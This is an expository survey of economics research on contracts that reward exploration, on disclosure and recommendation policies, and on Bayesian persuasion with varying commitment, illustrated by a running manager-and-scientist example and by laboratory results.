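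The manager expects to pay 0.325 × 18 + 0.275 × 4 = 6.95. If she paid the same bonus for every success, the bonus would have to be 29, because exploring adds only 0.05 to the expected number of successes. She would then expect to pay about 30. If she paid only for a success in the first period, no bonus would be large enough.

Even the cheaper contract may not be worth offering. The principal can get routine work in both periods by paying only 4 per success, for an expected total of 4. Exploration costs her 2.95 more and produces 0.05 more successes, so each success would have to be worth at least 59 to her to justify the expense. Manso points out that a longer horizon, or colleagues who could copy a successful method, would make it worth sacrificing more early output.

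Sometimes the principal should pay the agent for failing. In Manso's example, the new method succeeds with probability 0.3 at first and 0.7 after one success. A first failure is therefore 1.4 times as likely under exploration as under routine work, while two successes are less likely (0.21 against 0.25). If both methods take one unit of effort, his formulas give payments of 13.3 for two successes, 4 for a failure followed by a success, and 0.67 for an early failure. An agent who failed on purpose to collect the 0.67 would lose his chance of earning the 13.3.

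All of these schemes depend on the manager keeping her word. After a first success on the new project, a wage of about 4.2 is enough to keep the scientist from idling in the second period. If he expects her to pay 4.2 instead of the promised 18, he won't explore. Manso proves that a principal who can offer only one period's pay at a time must spend more to get exploration, and sometimes can't get it at all. In the running example, the manager couldn't get it even if the two projects took the same effort.

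Threatening to fire the agent after an early failure discourages idling, but it also makes the routine project more attractive, because routine work is less likely to fail. When the agent's main temptation is routine work, Manso finds that the principal should commit to keeping him after a failure, even in some cases where firing him at that point would save money. Manso gives academic tenure as an example. If the principal does fire an executive after an early failure, a golden parachute (a payment on dismissal) can provide the reward for failure. The agent also needs to learn his first result promptly so that he knows whether to continue.

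A stated tolerance for failure may not be enough. Manso describes a Bank of America team that could test new services in 25 branches and had a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader said the team was still trying to win over the rest of the bank and feared that too many failures would prevent this. The bank's executives considered raising the target to 40%.

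Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, find another reason to pay more for later success. Their agent has no routine project, so he either works or idles. The project can succeed only if it is good and he works, and one success completes it. Each period of work without a success makes him more pessimistic, so the bonus has to rise over time to keep him working. Only the agent knows his ability. The principal typically has less able agents stop too early, so that able agents have less to gain by pretending to be less able.

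In Manso's model, an early success always makes the agent more willing to continue. Mudekereza finds that it can make an agent who doubts the models less willing to continue.

### Lemonade stands and research grants

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the pay scheme in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. The experiments had 379 participants. Each ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, the price, and the lemonade's colour, sugar and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a reasonably profitable recipe for the business district and mentioned that he had never tried another location. The best location was the school, but only with a very different recipe. A participant who moved there and kept most of the old recipe earned less than before.

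The three main groups differed only in their pay, which the experimenters counted in francs worth one US cent each.

| Pay | Participants | In the best location at the end | Average profit in the final period (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage of 50 francs per period | 51 | 60% | 120 |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 40% | 111 |
| Half of the profits from the last ten periods | 47 | 80% | 140 |

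Paying for late results alone worked best, although those participants earned nothing from half of their work. In the first ten periods they chose a new location 82% of the time, compared with 51% for those who received a share of all profits. Exploring didn't reduce the pay of people on a fixed wage either, but they explored less carefully. Only 55% of them kept full notes on their choices and profits, compared with 82% of those paid for late results. The difference between the fixed wage and the share of all profits is statistically weaker than the other two pairwise differences.

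Two other groups received half of the late profits, but their game ended after ten periods if they had earned less than 800 francs by then. In the first group, only 45% of participants finished in the best location. In the second, which was promised 250 francs for being stopped early, 65% did. The size of the threat's effect depends on the threshold, which Ederer and Manso set low enough for participants to reach without exploring. A threshold that required exploration might have encouraged it.

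The experimenters assigned the pay schemes at random, so the pay almost certainly caused the differences. It is less clear whether the differences would be as large outside the laboratory, because the experimenters designed the game to reward exploration and a session lasted about an hour.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso's *Incentives and Creativity* (2009) looked for the same effect over whole scientific careers. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, supports biologists for about five years at a time and usually renews them at least once. It lets them change direction, gives them detailed feedback, and winds down their funding over two years if it doesn't renew them. The standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health pays for a specified project over three to five years, and its reviewers are less forgiving of failure.

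The institute was as tolerant in practice as it said it would be. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second. A scientist's achievements affected the chance of renewal at the second review but had no clear effect at the first.

The study compared 69 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 348 winners of early-career prizes, most of whom relied on federal grants. It gave more statistical weight to prize-winners whose earlier records resembled those of the appointees, and then compared how each group's output changed. Appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 5% by 55%, and it nearly doubled the number among the top 1%. The appointees also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. The two groups performed about equally for the first three years,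 and the gap opened only after four or five.

The increase in failures is the most persuasive of these findings. If the institute had merely picked better scientists, one would expect more successes and fewer failures. But the study can't rule out that the selection committee recognised people who were about to take more risks anyway. It also can't separate the effect of tolerance for failure from the effects of longer funding, better feedback and the freedom to change projects. The institute's scientists also had generous budgets, and they did not publish more per dollar than the others. The lemonade experiment isolates the effect of pay, so the two studies are more convincing together than alone.

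### Getting others to explore by withholding results

Suppose the manager has two scientists who each work for one period, and the second can see the first one's result. A trial of the new project would produce information worth 0.10, but only the second scientist would benefit from it. The first scientist therefore compares the new project's 0.45 with the routine project's 0.5 and chooses the routine one. The second then starts with no new information about the new project and makes the same choice, as would a hundred successors.

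Users of a website that recommends restaurants or driving routes are in a similar position, and the site may be unable or unwilling to pay them. Kremer, Mansour and Perry asked how a principal could get these users to explore by controlling what they learn about one another's results. In *Exploration and Persuasion* (2021), Slivkins treats the problem as Bayesian persuasion in which the sender's evidence comes from earlier agents.

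The method needs a past result that could make the new project look better. The running example has none, because everyone knows the routine project's success rate and nobody has tried the new one. Suppose instead that each project has a fixed yield, unknown until someone tries it. The routine project yields 0.3 or 0.7 and the new one 0.1 or 0.8, with equal probability in each case, so the averages are still 0.5 and 0.45. The first user chooses the routine project, and only the principal sees its yield.

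If the principal published every result, the second user would try the new method when the routine one had yielded 0.3. He would stay with the routine one when it had yielded 0.7, as would everyone after him. In the quarter of cases where the routine method yields 0.7 and the new one would yield 0.8, users would never learn that the new method is better.

The principal can do better by sending only a recommendation. She recommends the new method whenever the routine one yielded 0.3, and also with probability x when it yielded 0.7. A user who receives this recommendation expects (0.3 + 0.7x) / (1 + x) from the routine method, which is at most 0.45 if x is at most 0.6. At x = 0.6, he tries the new method 80% of the time instead of 50%. (If he stays with the routine method when the two look equally good, x must be slightly below 0.6.) Slivkins proves that no other disclosure rule does better.

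The recommendation leaves the second user worse off than full disclosure would. He expects a yield of 0.5, the same as if he had heard nothing, instead of 0.575. Each later user's expected yield rises from 0.625 to 0.64, because the principal can recommend the better of the methods that people have tried. The second user's loss of 0.075 is five times the gain to each later user, so five later users are needed to offset it. With thousands of users the policy is clearly worthwhile, although one may still object to deliberately giving the second user less useful advice than the principal could.

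When results are noisy and there are many rounds, finding the best policy is much harder. Slivkins describes a simple alternative called hidden persuasion. With a small probability ε, the principal recommends an option she wants explored, and otherwise she recommends the option that looks best on the evidence so far. An agent can't tell which kind he has received, but if ε is small enough he follows the recommendation because it probably reflects what others have learned.

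A value of ε is safe if it is less than a third of the average amount by which the new option looks better than the old one on the principal's evidence. The average is over all possible evidence, and the amount counts as zero when the new option looks worse. In the example, the new method looks better by 0.15 half the time, so ε can be just under 0.025. The exact calculation allowed 0.6, so the rule is much stricter than necessary here, but it works whatever the principal wants someone to explore.

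Exploration through recommendations can bring large long-run gains. With full disclosure, the expected loss from not knowing the best option grows in proportion to the number of agents, under mild conditions on the prior. If an algorithm could choose for the agents, the loss would grow only with the square root of their number, apart from logarithmic factors. But recommendations produce this exploration only if agents reason correctly about the principal's policy, believe she will stick to it, and can't see one another's results. A site that publishes every review therefore can't use this method.

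### When the principal has no prior

Both Manso's contracts and the recommendation policies assume that the principal and the agent share a prior. But an engineer who proposes a new product feature often knows much more about its quality than his employer does. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that has no prior over what the engineer knows. The feature has either a default value that both sides know or an alternative value that only the engineer knows. He decides whether to run a costly test on real users, and the company launches the feature if its measured effect passes a fixed threshold.

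Because the test is noisy, a feature with no effect still passes 2.5% of the time under a common standard. If running the test takes the engineer one unit of effort, a bonus worth more than 40 units for each launch would make it worthwhile for him to test features he knows are useless.

Paying him a share of the feature's long-run value seems safer, but companies can rarely make employees pay for large losses. Suppose the test costs him 1 unit and the company 3. If he receives a quarter of the value, including a quarter of any loss, he gains from a test exactly when it increases their total surplus, and the company keeps three-quarters of that surplus. If his losses are capped, a harmful feature that passes by chance costs him less than a quarter of the loss, so he can profit from some tests that reduce the total surplus.

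Liu and colleagues judge each contract by a guarantee. They compare the company's expected profit with what it could earn if it knew everything the engineer knows, and look for the contract that secures the largest fraction of that amount for every possible alternative value. They consider only contracts that combine a launch bonus with a share of the value. The best combination depends on the default value:

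- If the default is low, some contract always secures a positive fraction. The company needs only one of the two instruments, and when the default value is zero the launch bonus alone is best.
- If the default is high, the result depends on how much the engineer can lose. When he can lose very little, no contract secures anything. With a moderate limit the company needs both instruments, and with a generous one it needs only the share.

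The launch bonus does well at a default of zero because it gives the engineer a smaller part of the surplus than a share does when a test is barely worth running. The share gives more because it pays more for each launch as the feature's alternative value rises, while the bonus pays more only because a launch becomes more likely.

With a high default, moderately harmful features do the most damage, because the test misses them more often than disastrous ones, which it nearly always catches. The contract therefore has to encourage tests when the alternative is very bad or good enough, and discourage them in between. At most one combination of bonus and share does this.

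These guarantees still require the company to know the default value and its probability. If the engineer's private knowledge could be almost any distribution of quality, no contract of this kind guarantees the company a positive fraction of the profit on every worthwhile test. The company can get a guarantee only for tests whose expected surplus is high enough, and the best contract then combines a launch bonus with a share of the value.

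## What commitment adds to mere talk

The prosecutor's investigation and the manager's pilot study work because the sender chooses the rule in advance and can't alter the result. If the prosecutor instead learned privately whether the defendant was guilty and could then tell the judge anything, her conviction rate would fall from 60% to zero.

If some statement led the judge to convict, the prosecutor would make it about every defendant, because she wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge would then learn nothing from it, his estimate of guilt would stay at 0.3, and he would acquit. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proves that the same thing happens whenever the sender can say anything without penalty, nobody can check what she says, and she always wants more of the same action from the receiver.

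On a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief, a sender who can commit can draw a line between any two points on either side of the prior, and her expected payoff is the line's height at the prior. With cheap talk the line must be flat, as Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) explain in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, because she would never send a message that gave her a lower payoff than another. The prosecutor's payoff is 1 only at beliefs of 0.5 or more, and beliefs that average to the prior of 0.3 can't all be that high, so cheap talk leaves the payoff at 0.

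### When interests partly overlap

Crawford and Sobel's sender can say something useful because she and the receiver partly agree. Suppose the manager knows θ, the ideal share of the scientist's time for a new project, while the scientist knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. He wants to spend exactly θ on the project, and she wants him to spend θ + 0.1. Each loses the square of the distance between the share he spends and their own target.

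If he believed exact reports, she would add 0.1 to each one. But she can credibly tell him whether θ is above or below 0.3. He then spends the midpoint of that range, 0.65 if θ is above 0.3 and 0.15 if it is below. When θ is 0.3, she wants him to spend 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so she prefers that he spend 0.15 when θ is smaller and 0.65 when it is larger.

If she wants him to exceed θ by b, the cutoff is 1/2 − 2b. More ranges would tell him more, but each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it. With b = 0.1, three ranges would need a total width above 1.2, but only 1 is available. Once b reaches 0.25, even two ranges are impossible.

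In the running example, the manager wants the scientist to try the new project under both models, so nothing she says about them will persuade him. Little lists four other ways for a sender to be believed: messages that are easier to send when the news is good, evidence the receiver can check, a reputation to protect, and commitment.

Without commitment, a prosecutor who knows the truth and can withhold proof but not forge it proves guilt whenever she can. The judge treats silence as a sign of innocence, so he convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. To reach a 60% conviction rate, she must commit to an investigation that leaves some innocent defendants looking guilty.

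### A report that somebody may have rewritten

Most institutions fall between full commitment and none. In Lipnowski and colleagues' model, the sender announces a reporting rule, and the report follows it with probability χ. Otherwise she learns the state and sends whatever message suits her. The receiver can't tell whether the report followed the rule.

A prosecutor who can interfere always reports g, the result that points to guilt. If the planned investigation returns g for a fraction x of innocent defendants, the judge sees g for a fraction χx + (1 − χ) of them overall. The judge convicts after g only if this fraction is at most 3/7. The prosecutor can offset her own interference by planning a stricter investigation, with x = (3/7 − (1 − χ)) / χ.

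| Probability χ that the report follows the plan | Planned rate of g for innocent defendants | Conviction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 60% |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0% | 60% |
| Below 4/7 | No plan is strict enough | 0% |

At χ = 4/7, the plan calls for clearing every innocent defendant, but only 40 of the 70 innocent people in every 100 defendants get an honest report. The other 30 get a false one, the same number as under full commitment. If χ falls any further, the false reports outnumber the guilty defendants, and the judge stops convicting.

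For problems with two states and two actions, *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) gives the critical level as (q − μ) / (q(1 − μ)), where μ is the prior and q is the belief at which the receiver acts. For the prosecutor this is 0.2 / 0.35, or 4/7. The research manager starts from a prior of 0.5, close to the scientist's threshold weight (also 4/7, by coincidence), so her critical level is only 1/4. She could rewrite three reports in four and still get the scientist to try the project 87.5% of the time. With a prior of 0.2, she would need the report to follow the plan 81% of the time.

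Lipnowski and colleagues prove that a sudden collapse like the prosecutor's occurs at some prior and some χ in every problem where the sender has a state she would rather not reveal. It almost never occurs at χ = 1, so a small risk of interference usually lowers the sender's payoff only slightly.

A receiver with more than two options may even benefit when the sender is less credible. In one of their examples, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and the economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, nothing if it thinks the probability is below 1/4, and 1 otherwise. With full commitment, the central bank's report raises the firm's estimate to 3/4 half of the time and lowers it to 1/4 the other half. Average investment is 1.5, and the firm's expected profit is 0.25, the same as with no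 report.

If χ is 2/3, the firm believes good news only if the bank plans to reveal everything. Average investment falls to 1.33, but the firm's expected profit rises to 0.33 because it now stays out altogether after bad news. The judge doesn't benefit in this way, since the prosecutor's original plan already made him certain of innocence whenever he acquitted.

These calculations assume that the sender can steer the receiver to the equilibrium she likes best. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) notes that this is harder to defend when her commitment is weak. If χ is 0.8 and the judge plans to acquit whatever he hears, an interfering prosecutor gains nothing from any message. The judge may then suspect that the rewritten g reports are all about innocent people, which would justify acquitting. The prosecutor can rule out this acquittal by planning to return g for just under 18% of innocent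 defendants instead of 29%. The judge then convicts after g whatever he suspects about the rewritten reports, and her conviction rate is about 54%.

### Where commitment comes from

Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that their commitment assumption is strong, but they describe several settings where it is roughly true. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and prosecutors will readily disclose the rest. A school can commit to a coarse grading policy, and a university department can commit to what it asks for in a tenure review. Leading medical journals consider a clinical trial only if its organisers registered it before enrolling anyone. Sometimes the receiver sees the test himself, as when he tries a limited version of some software.

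"Bayesian Persuasion" shows that the outcome is the same even if the sender sees the test result privately and can withhold it, provided that the receiver knows which test she ran and she can't forge a result. He will read her silence as bad news. If she can't commit at all, no form of communication can gain her more than she would gain with commitment.

Registration protects the receiver less than it seems to, because a company can run further trials without registering them. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, model a sender who commits to one public experiment and may then run others in private, publishing only the results she likes. They cite a study of 4,209 trials whose sponsors had to report results to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019, which found that only 40.9% met the one-year deadline.

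Whether this freedom hurts the sender depends on whether a secret follow-up could still help her after her best experiment. The prosecutor loses nothing, because the judge already convicts after g and is certain of innocence after i.

But suppose a receiver chooses action 0 if he thinks the probability of the good state is below 1/3, action 2 if it is at least 1/3 but below 2/3, and action 3 otherwise, and the sender wants the highest number. If the prior is 1/2, her best experiment leaves his belief at 1/3 half of the time, and he then chooses 2. In that case she could secretly run a conclusive test and publish it only if it showed the good state, which would raise his action to 3. A receiver who suspects this will treat her silence as evidence of a bad result. If he is uncertain enough about how many extra tests she can run, she can't reach her full-commitment payoff in any equilibrium.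 If he knew the number, she could run that many uninformative tests and publish them all to show that she was hiding nothing.

A receiver who can't inspect the test may still know how often it gives each result. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) examines a sender who can tamper with individual results as long as the overall frequencies stay the same. The prosecutor has no reason to tamper, because a 60% rate of g gets her the same number of convictions whichever defendants receive it. But if a sender gains most from a higher action in the states where the receiver least wants to take it, she will swap the results, and he will learn nothing from them.

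Little objects that models of commitment suit most political persuasion poorly. Theorists have adopted these models quickly, but Little finds their insights mainly technical and of limited help in explaining campaigns, partisan media and lobbying. A candidate can't bind herself to a rule for when she will praise her own record, and few viewers know how a television station picks its stories. Much advertising has the same problem. A research laboratory can commit more easily because it can write down a protocol, keep the raw data and let the scientist inspect both.

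### Earning belief over time

A sender who deals with many receivers has a reputation to protect. Ko (2025), in *Persuasion in the Long Run*, reports that Best and Quigley (2024) show that a sender without commitment can reach the full-commitment outcome if receivers get only coarse feedback about her past messages. Mathevet and co-authors (2024) study receivers who gradually learn what type of sender they face, so that her reputation takes the place of commitment.

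In Ko's model, a reputation can fail even when the sender is honest. A seller commits to a test of product quality and keeps to it. Buyers consider two explanations of their experience: either the test works as the seller announced, or its results are noise unrelated to quality. They start by trusting the seller and switch to the second explanation if it fits their experience better by some fixed factor.

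A run of bad purchases can make a working test look like noise. Suppose, as in the judge example, that 30% of products are good, buyers want at least a 50% chance of a good one, and the test passes every good product and 3/7 of the bad ones. Half of all purchases then turn out badly. In any period, the probability of a bad purchase is 0.3 if the test works and 0.42 if it passes 60% of products regardless of quality. Each bad purchase therefore multiplies the odds that the test is noise by 1.4, and each good purchase multiplies them by 0.6.

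If buyers switch at a factor of 1.3, one bad purchase at the start is enough to make them switch. They then stop buying, so they learn nothing more about quality and never come back. About 70% of sellers would eventually lose their buyers this way, and long-run sales would average less than 20% of periods. With a fully revealing test, a seller would make sales in only 30% of periods, but buyers would never have a reason to doubt the test, so a patient seller should choose it. If buyers switch only at a factor of 2 or more, sellers still sell more on average with the usual test.

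The problem arises because buyers never see the quality of what they turn down. Ko proves that the receivers almost surely end up trusting the true test if every action reveals the state afterwards.

### Commitment in the laboratory

Fréchette and colleagues tested partial commitment with 384 undergraduates at New York University. In each round, the computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red, and the receiver earned $2 for guessing correctly. First the sender publicly chose a rule for which message to send for each colour. Then she saw the ball and could secretly change her rule. The original rule determined the message with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the session.

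Senders could lie about the colour in half of the sessions, and in the other half they could withhold it but not misstate it. Each person played 25 rounds in a fixed role with changing partners, and the analysis uses the last ten.

When senders can lie, the critical level of commitment is 50%. A fully committed sender should report red for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. When senders can't lie, commitment should have the opposite effect and reduce how much they reveal. A sender without commitment reveals everything. A committed sender can agree in advance to stay silent about red balls, so that when she is silent about some blue balls, the receiver thinks they may be red.

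The experimenters measured how informative the messages were by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfect Bayesian would make. The correlation is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they reveal the colour.

| | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | 100% commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders can lie: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Senders can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
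| Senders can't lie: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Senders can't lie: observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Commitment changed behaviour in both predicted directions. Senders also departed from their public rules when they could. In the sessions with 80% commitment and lying allowed, their public rules had a correlation of 0.43, while their secret revisions had a correlation of 0.02. Receivers paid more attention to the public rule when it was more likely to bind.

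The sizes of the effects fit the theory less well. With full commitment, the ability to lie should not affect the correlation, but it was 0.34 when senders could lie and 0.77 when they couldn't. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness". Some senders behaved as though they had no commitment, claiming red every time if they could lie and revealing the colour if they couldn't. A dislike of lying would not explain the low correlation, because it would make the messages more informative.

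The 0.34 somewhat exaggerates the shortfall, though. A rule counts as worthless under the correlation if its best message leaves a Bayesian just below 0.5, and a careless attempt at the optimal rule can easily fall short in this way. Another measure is the difference between a Bayesian's average belief in red when the ball is red and his average when it is blue. With full commitment and lying allowed, this difference was 0.30, close to the predicted 0.25.

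Other experiments had broadly similar results. Fréchette and colleagues describe one by Aristidou and co-authors (2019) in which principals could influence agents with either information or money. Principals kept more of the gains when they used information, and their strategies were on average close to the predicted ones. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) lists two more laboratory studies from 2023 but finds little evidence from outside the laboratory. One obstacle is that researchers rarely know what a real sender wants. The paper gives two conditions that observed choices meet if and only if Bayesian persuasion by a sender with any preferences could explain those choices.

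### Agents who learn from the record

The judge knows the prior and how the investigation works. Many agents know neither, but deal with the same principal repeatedly and can see how each of her messages turned out. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) models this over T rounds. In each round, the agent uses his past experience to decide how to respond to each message. The principal then chooses her signal for that round, and no earlier promise binds her.

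Persuasion and cheap talk are then the same game. The agent responds to the past results of "go", so an announcement about what it will mean today does not affect him, whether or not the principal could be held to it.

Lin and Chen assume that the agent has no regret in the long run. Looking back, he may find that some fixed response to each message would have earned him more, but the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds T grows. Many standard learning algorithms have this property, and the agent can use them without knowing the prior.

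Suppose the manager brings the scientist a long series of new ideas, half of them sound. She always uses the same pilot study, which returns "go" for every sound idea and 70% of unsound ones. Ideas marked "go" succeed 51% of the time, slightly more often than routine work, so he learns to try them. He eventually tries 85% of her ideas, close to the 87.5% she could reach if she were able to commit and he knew the prior.

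In general, the principal can get close to her full-commitment payoff by using one well-chosen signal throughout. She needs to know only an upper limit on the agent's regret. Her shortfall is at most proportional to the square root of his regret per round, so with standard algorithms she may need 16 times as many rounds to halve it. The shortfall can shrink this slowly because the best signals leave the agent almost indifferent, so a mistake that barely lowers his payoff can greatly reduce hers.

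Suppose she tries to do better by building up trust and then abusing it. She reports truthfully on the first 100 ideas, and the scientist tries about 50 of them. He gains 0.3 expected successes on each compared with routine work, or 15 in total. If she then marks every idea "go", he loses 0.05 on each, so his gain is used up after 300 more ideas. By then he has tried 350 of the 400 ideas, or 87.5%.

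No other scheme would beat that figure in the long run. A no-regret scientist does at least about as well as he would by always doing routine work, so the obedience condition that limited the manager's single study still applies, up to a vanishing error.

With three actions, the principal can exploit some of these learners. Lin and Chen's example has two equally likely states, A and B. The agent's payoff from action L is slightly positive in A and −1 in B. His payoff from M is −1 in A and 1 in B, and his payoff from R is always 0. The principal cares only about R, which gives her −2 in A and 2 in B. Her average payoff can't exceed zero if the agent knows her signal.

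Now suppose that for each message the agent tends to choose whichever action would have earned him the most so far. For the first half of the game, the principal sends message 1 in state A and message 2 in state B, and he learns to answer with L and M. Then she swaps the messages:

- After message 1, the state is now B. L soon loses its small lead, while M still has a bad record from the first half, so he chooses R and she earns 2.
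- After message 2, the state is now A. M has built up such a large lead that he keeps choosing it almost to the end, losing 1 each time.

The principal earns about 0.5 per round over the whole game. The agent has almost no regret in the usual sense, because no fixed response to either message would have done much better. But in the second half, every time he chose R after message 1, M would have been better.

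An agent who also learns from comparisons of this kind has what computer scientists call no swap regret. Lin and Chen prove that against such an agent the principal's average payoff can't stay above the full-commitment level, even if she knows his algorithm and sees his planned responses before choosing her signal. They assume he has no private information. In some other games, a principal can exploit even this kind of learner if he has private information.

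### Working without a shared prior

In Lin and Chen's model, the states still follow a fixed probability distribution, even if the agent doesn't know it. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) drops that assumption too. Its example is a drug company that designs a clinical trial for each new drug, while a regulator decides whether to approve it. The drugs' qualities can form any sequence, and both sides learn each drug's true quality afterwards.

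Unlike Lin and Chen's principal, this company commits to a procedure. It forecasts the quality of the next drug from the record, treats the forecast as a shared prior, and designs a trial that still works if the regulator's response is slightly off. The procedure doesn't use the regulator's past decisions, so he can't gain by misleading the company. Over time, the company does almost as well as it would have with the best single trial design for the whole sequence.

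This guarantee needs a stronger condition than low regret. A regulator with inside information could use it under some trial designs and ignore it under others. He would still look competent by ordinary standards, but the company could not predict what he would do. Camara and colleagues therefore require him to use whatever he knows consistently. They judge what he knows by how he would behave under other procedures.

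The forecasts must also be calibrated, so that about 30% of the drugs given a 30% chance of being good turn out to be good. With many possible states, calibration requires an impractical amount of data and computing time. Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, show that the forecasts need to be right on average only within groups of cases where they would lead the principal to choose the same policy and predict the same response from the agent. Their principal also avoids policies that leave the agent nearly indifferent when his choice matters to her. In problems with two states, such as a drug that works or doesn't, she can always avoid such policies with little loss.

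### When to believe a stated weight

A manager who tells the scientist that the high model deserves a weight of 0.7 has the same credibility problem as the prosecutor. If she would say 0.7 about any project she wanted him to try, he should ignore the number and keep his own 0.5. Mudekereza's principal can move the agent's prior only because the agent trusts the organisation behind it, and the agent needs a reason for that trust.

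One possible source of credibility is a record of past weights. If the laboratory has given many ideas a weight of 0.7 and about 70% of them proved sound, the scientist has good reason to accept the next 0.7. He can check the record without knowing how the laboratory chose its weights.

Such a record takes time to build. If the manager reports a 0.7 chance that each idea is sound when only half are, his reports imply a 59% success rate, but the observed rate is 45%. After about 50 projects, that gap is twice the typical sampling error. Few laboratories run 50 comparable projects under one manager, and the more novel a project is, the fewer past cases resemble it.

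A record of good calibration wouldn't stop her from steering him either. Suppose she gives seven of every eight ideas a weight of 4/7 and the eighth a weight of zero. If half of all ideas are sound, and every sound idea is among those weighted 4/7, her weights are perfectly calibrated. The scientist tries 87.5% of her ideas and gains nothing by it, just as with her best pilot study.

For a single project with no comparable predecessors, the manager has to support the weight in other ways. She can show him the evidence behind it, or let someone with no stake in the project set it. Before anyone knows which projects she will favour, the laboratory could also adopt a rule for turning evidence into weights.

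## Supplying the models by which an agent reads the data

Once the results are in, the manager can no longer choose what the scientist observes, but she can still offer him an explanation. Suppose his first attempt at the new project fails. By the laboratory's figures, the probability that the idea is sound drops from 0.5 to 0.18, and he should go back to routine work. She tells him that first attempts at sound ideas always fail, because it takes one run to calibrate the equipment. This gives him no new data, but if he believes it, he may carry on.

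*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) develops a theory of this kind of persuasion. In the paper, a model is a likelihood function, which gives the probability of each result in each state. The laboratory's success rates, 80% for a sound idea and 10% for an unsound one, together form one model. The manager's calibration story replaces it with another for the first attempt only.

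A model's fit is the probability it gives to what happened, averaged over the states using the agent's prior. The laboratory's model gave a failure a probability of 0.55, so its fit here is 0.55. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that the agent adopts the best-fitting model he has heard, then updates his prior with Bayes' rule as if that model were true.

### A better fit than the truth

In their main example, an investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur's sixth company. The first two failed and the next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, the investor thought every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. By default he assumes, correctly, that a single rate applies to all the companies. A persuader who wants him to invest suggests that the rate changed after the second company, so only the last three matter.

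| Model | Fit | Forecast for the sixth company |
|---|---|---|
| One success rate throughout | 1.7% | 57% |
| A new success rate after the second company | 8.3% | 80% |

The false model fits five times as well as the true one, so the investor adopts it. The persuader could put the break in four places, and this one gives both the best fit and the highest forecast.

If one rate applies to all five companies and every rate is equally likely, then in 30% of cases the record will, like this one, allow a story about a break that both raises the forecast and fits better than the true model. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that a longer record can make the problem worse, because it gives the persuader more places to put the break.

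Their investor is naive. He can judge a model but can't think of one himself, has no prior over models, and doesn't discount a model when the person offering it has something to gain. He also ignores that the persuader chose the break after seeing the record. Schwartzstein and Sunderam defend this last assumption by noting that even social scientists have only recently begun to register their hypotheses in advance.

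### The trade-off between fit and movement

A persuader can't combine a very good fit with a large change in beliefs. The movement in a state is its posterior probability divided by its prior probability. By Bayes' rule, this equals the probability the model assigns to the result in that state, divided by the model's fit. That probability can't exceed 1, so the fit can't exceed 1 divided by the movement. The state with the largest movement sets the tightest limit, and some model always reaches it.

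To keep the scientist on the new project, the manager has to raise the probability that the idea is sound from 0.5 to 4/7. That is a movement of 8/7, so her model can have a fit of at most 87.5%. She reaches this limit if she tells him that sound ideas always fail the first time and unsound ones fail three times in four. (The same arithmetic limited her best pilot study, which could bring him to 4/7 at most 87.5% of the time.)

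Her model only has to match the laboratory's fit of 55%, so she can make a much stronger claim. If she claims that only one in ten unsound ideas fails the first time, her model's fit is also 55%, and the failure raises the probability that the idea is sound to 0.91.

A scientist would probably dismiss that claim. The theory allows for this by letting the agent refuse to consider some models, but it takes the set he will consider as given, so it leaves out much of what limits a persuader in practice. It does explain why some claims fail even with an agent who will consider any model. Nobody can convince a basketball fan that one successful free throw marks a player as the next LeBron James, because such players are so rare that the claim would hold only if free throws were nearly impossible for everyone else.

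### When persuaders compete

Suppose a colleague wants the scientist to return to routine work and thinks 0.18 is the right probability. If the colleague defends the laboratory's model, the manager can beat it with a model that raises the scientist's probability to 0.91. The colleague does better by falsely claiming that unsound ideas always fail the first time and sound ones fail 22% of the time. This model also leads to 0.18, but it gives the observed failure a higher probability, 61%. The manager can then raise the scientist's probability no higher than 0.82.

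The colleague has an even stronger reply, which is that first attempts always fail, whatever the idea. This model fits the data perfectly, so the manager can't offer one that fits better. It also leaves the scientist at his prior of 0.5, which is too low for him to continue.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition generally pushes persuaders towards models that fit the data too well. If a model implies that the data were bound to turn out as they did, the agent learns nothing from them and keeps his prior. This gives an advantage to the persuader who wants beliefs close to that prior, whether or not the prior is accurate. It may also explain why one conversation can shift people's opinions a good deal while years of public argument hardly change them.

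### Offering the models in advance

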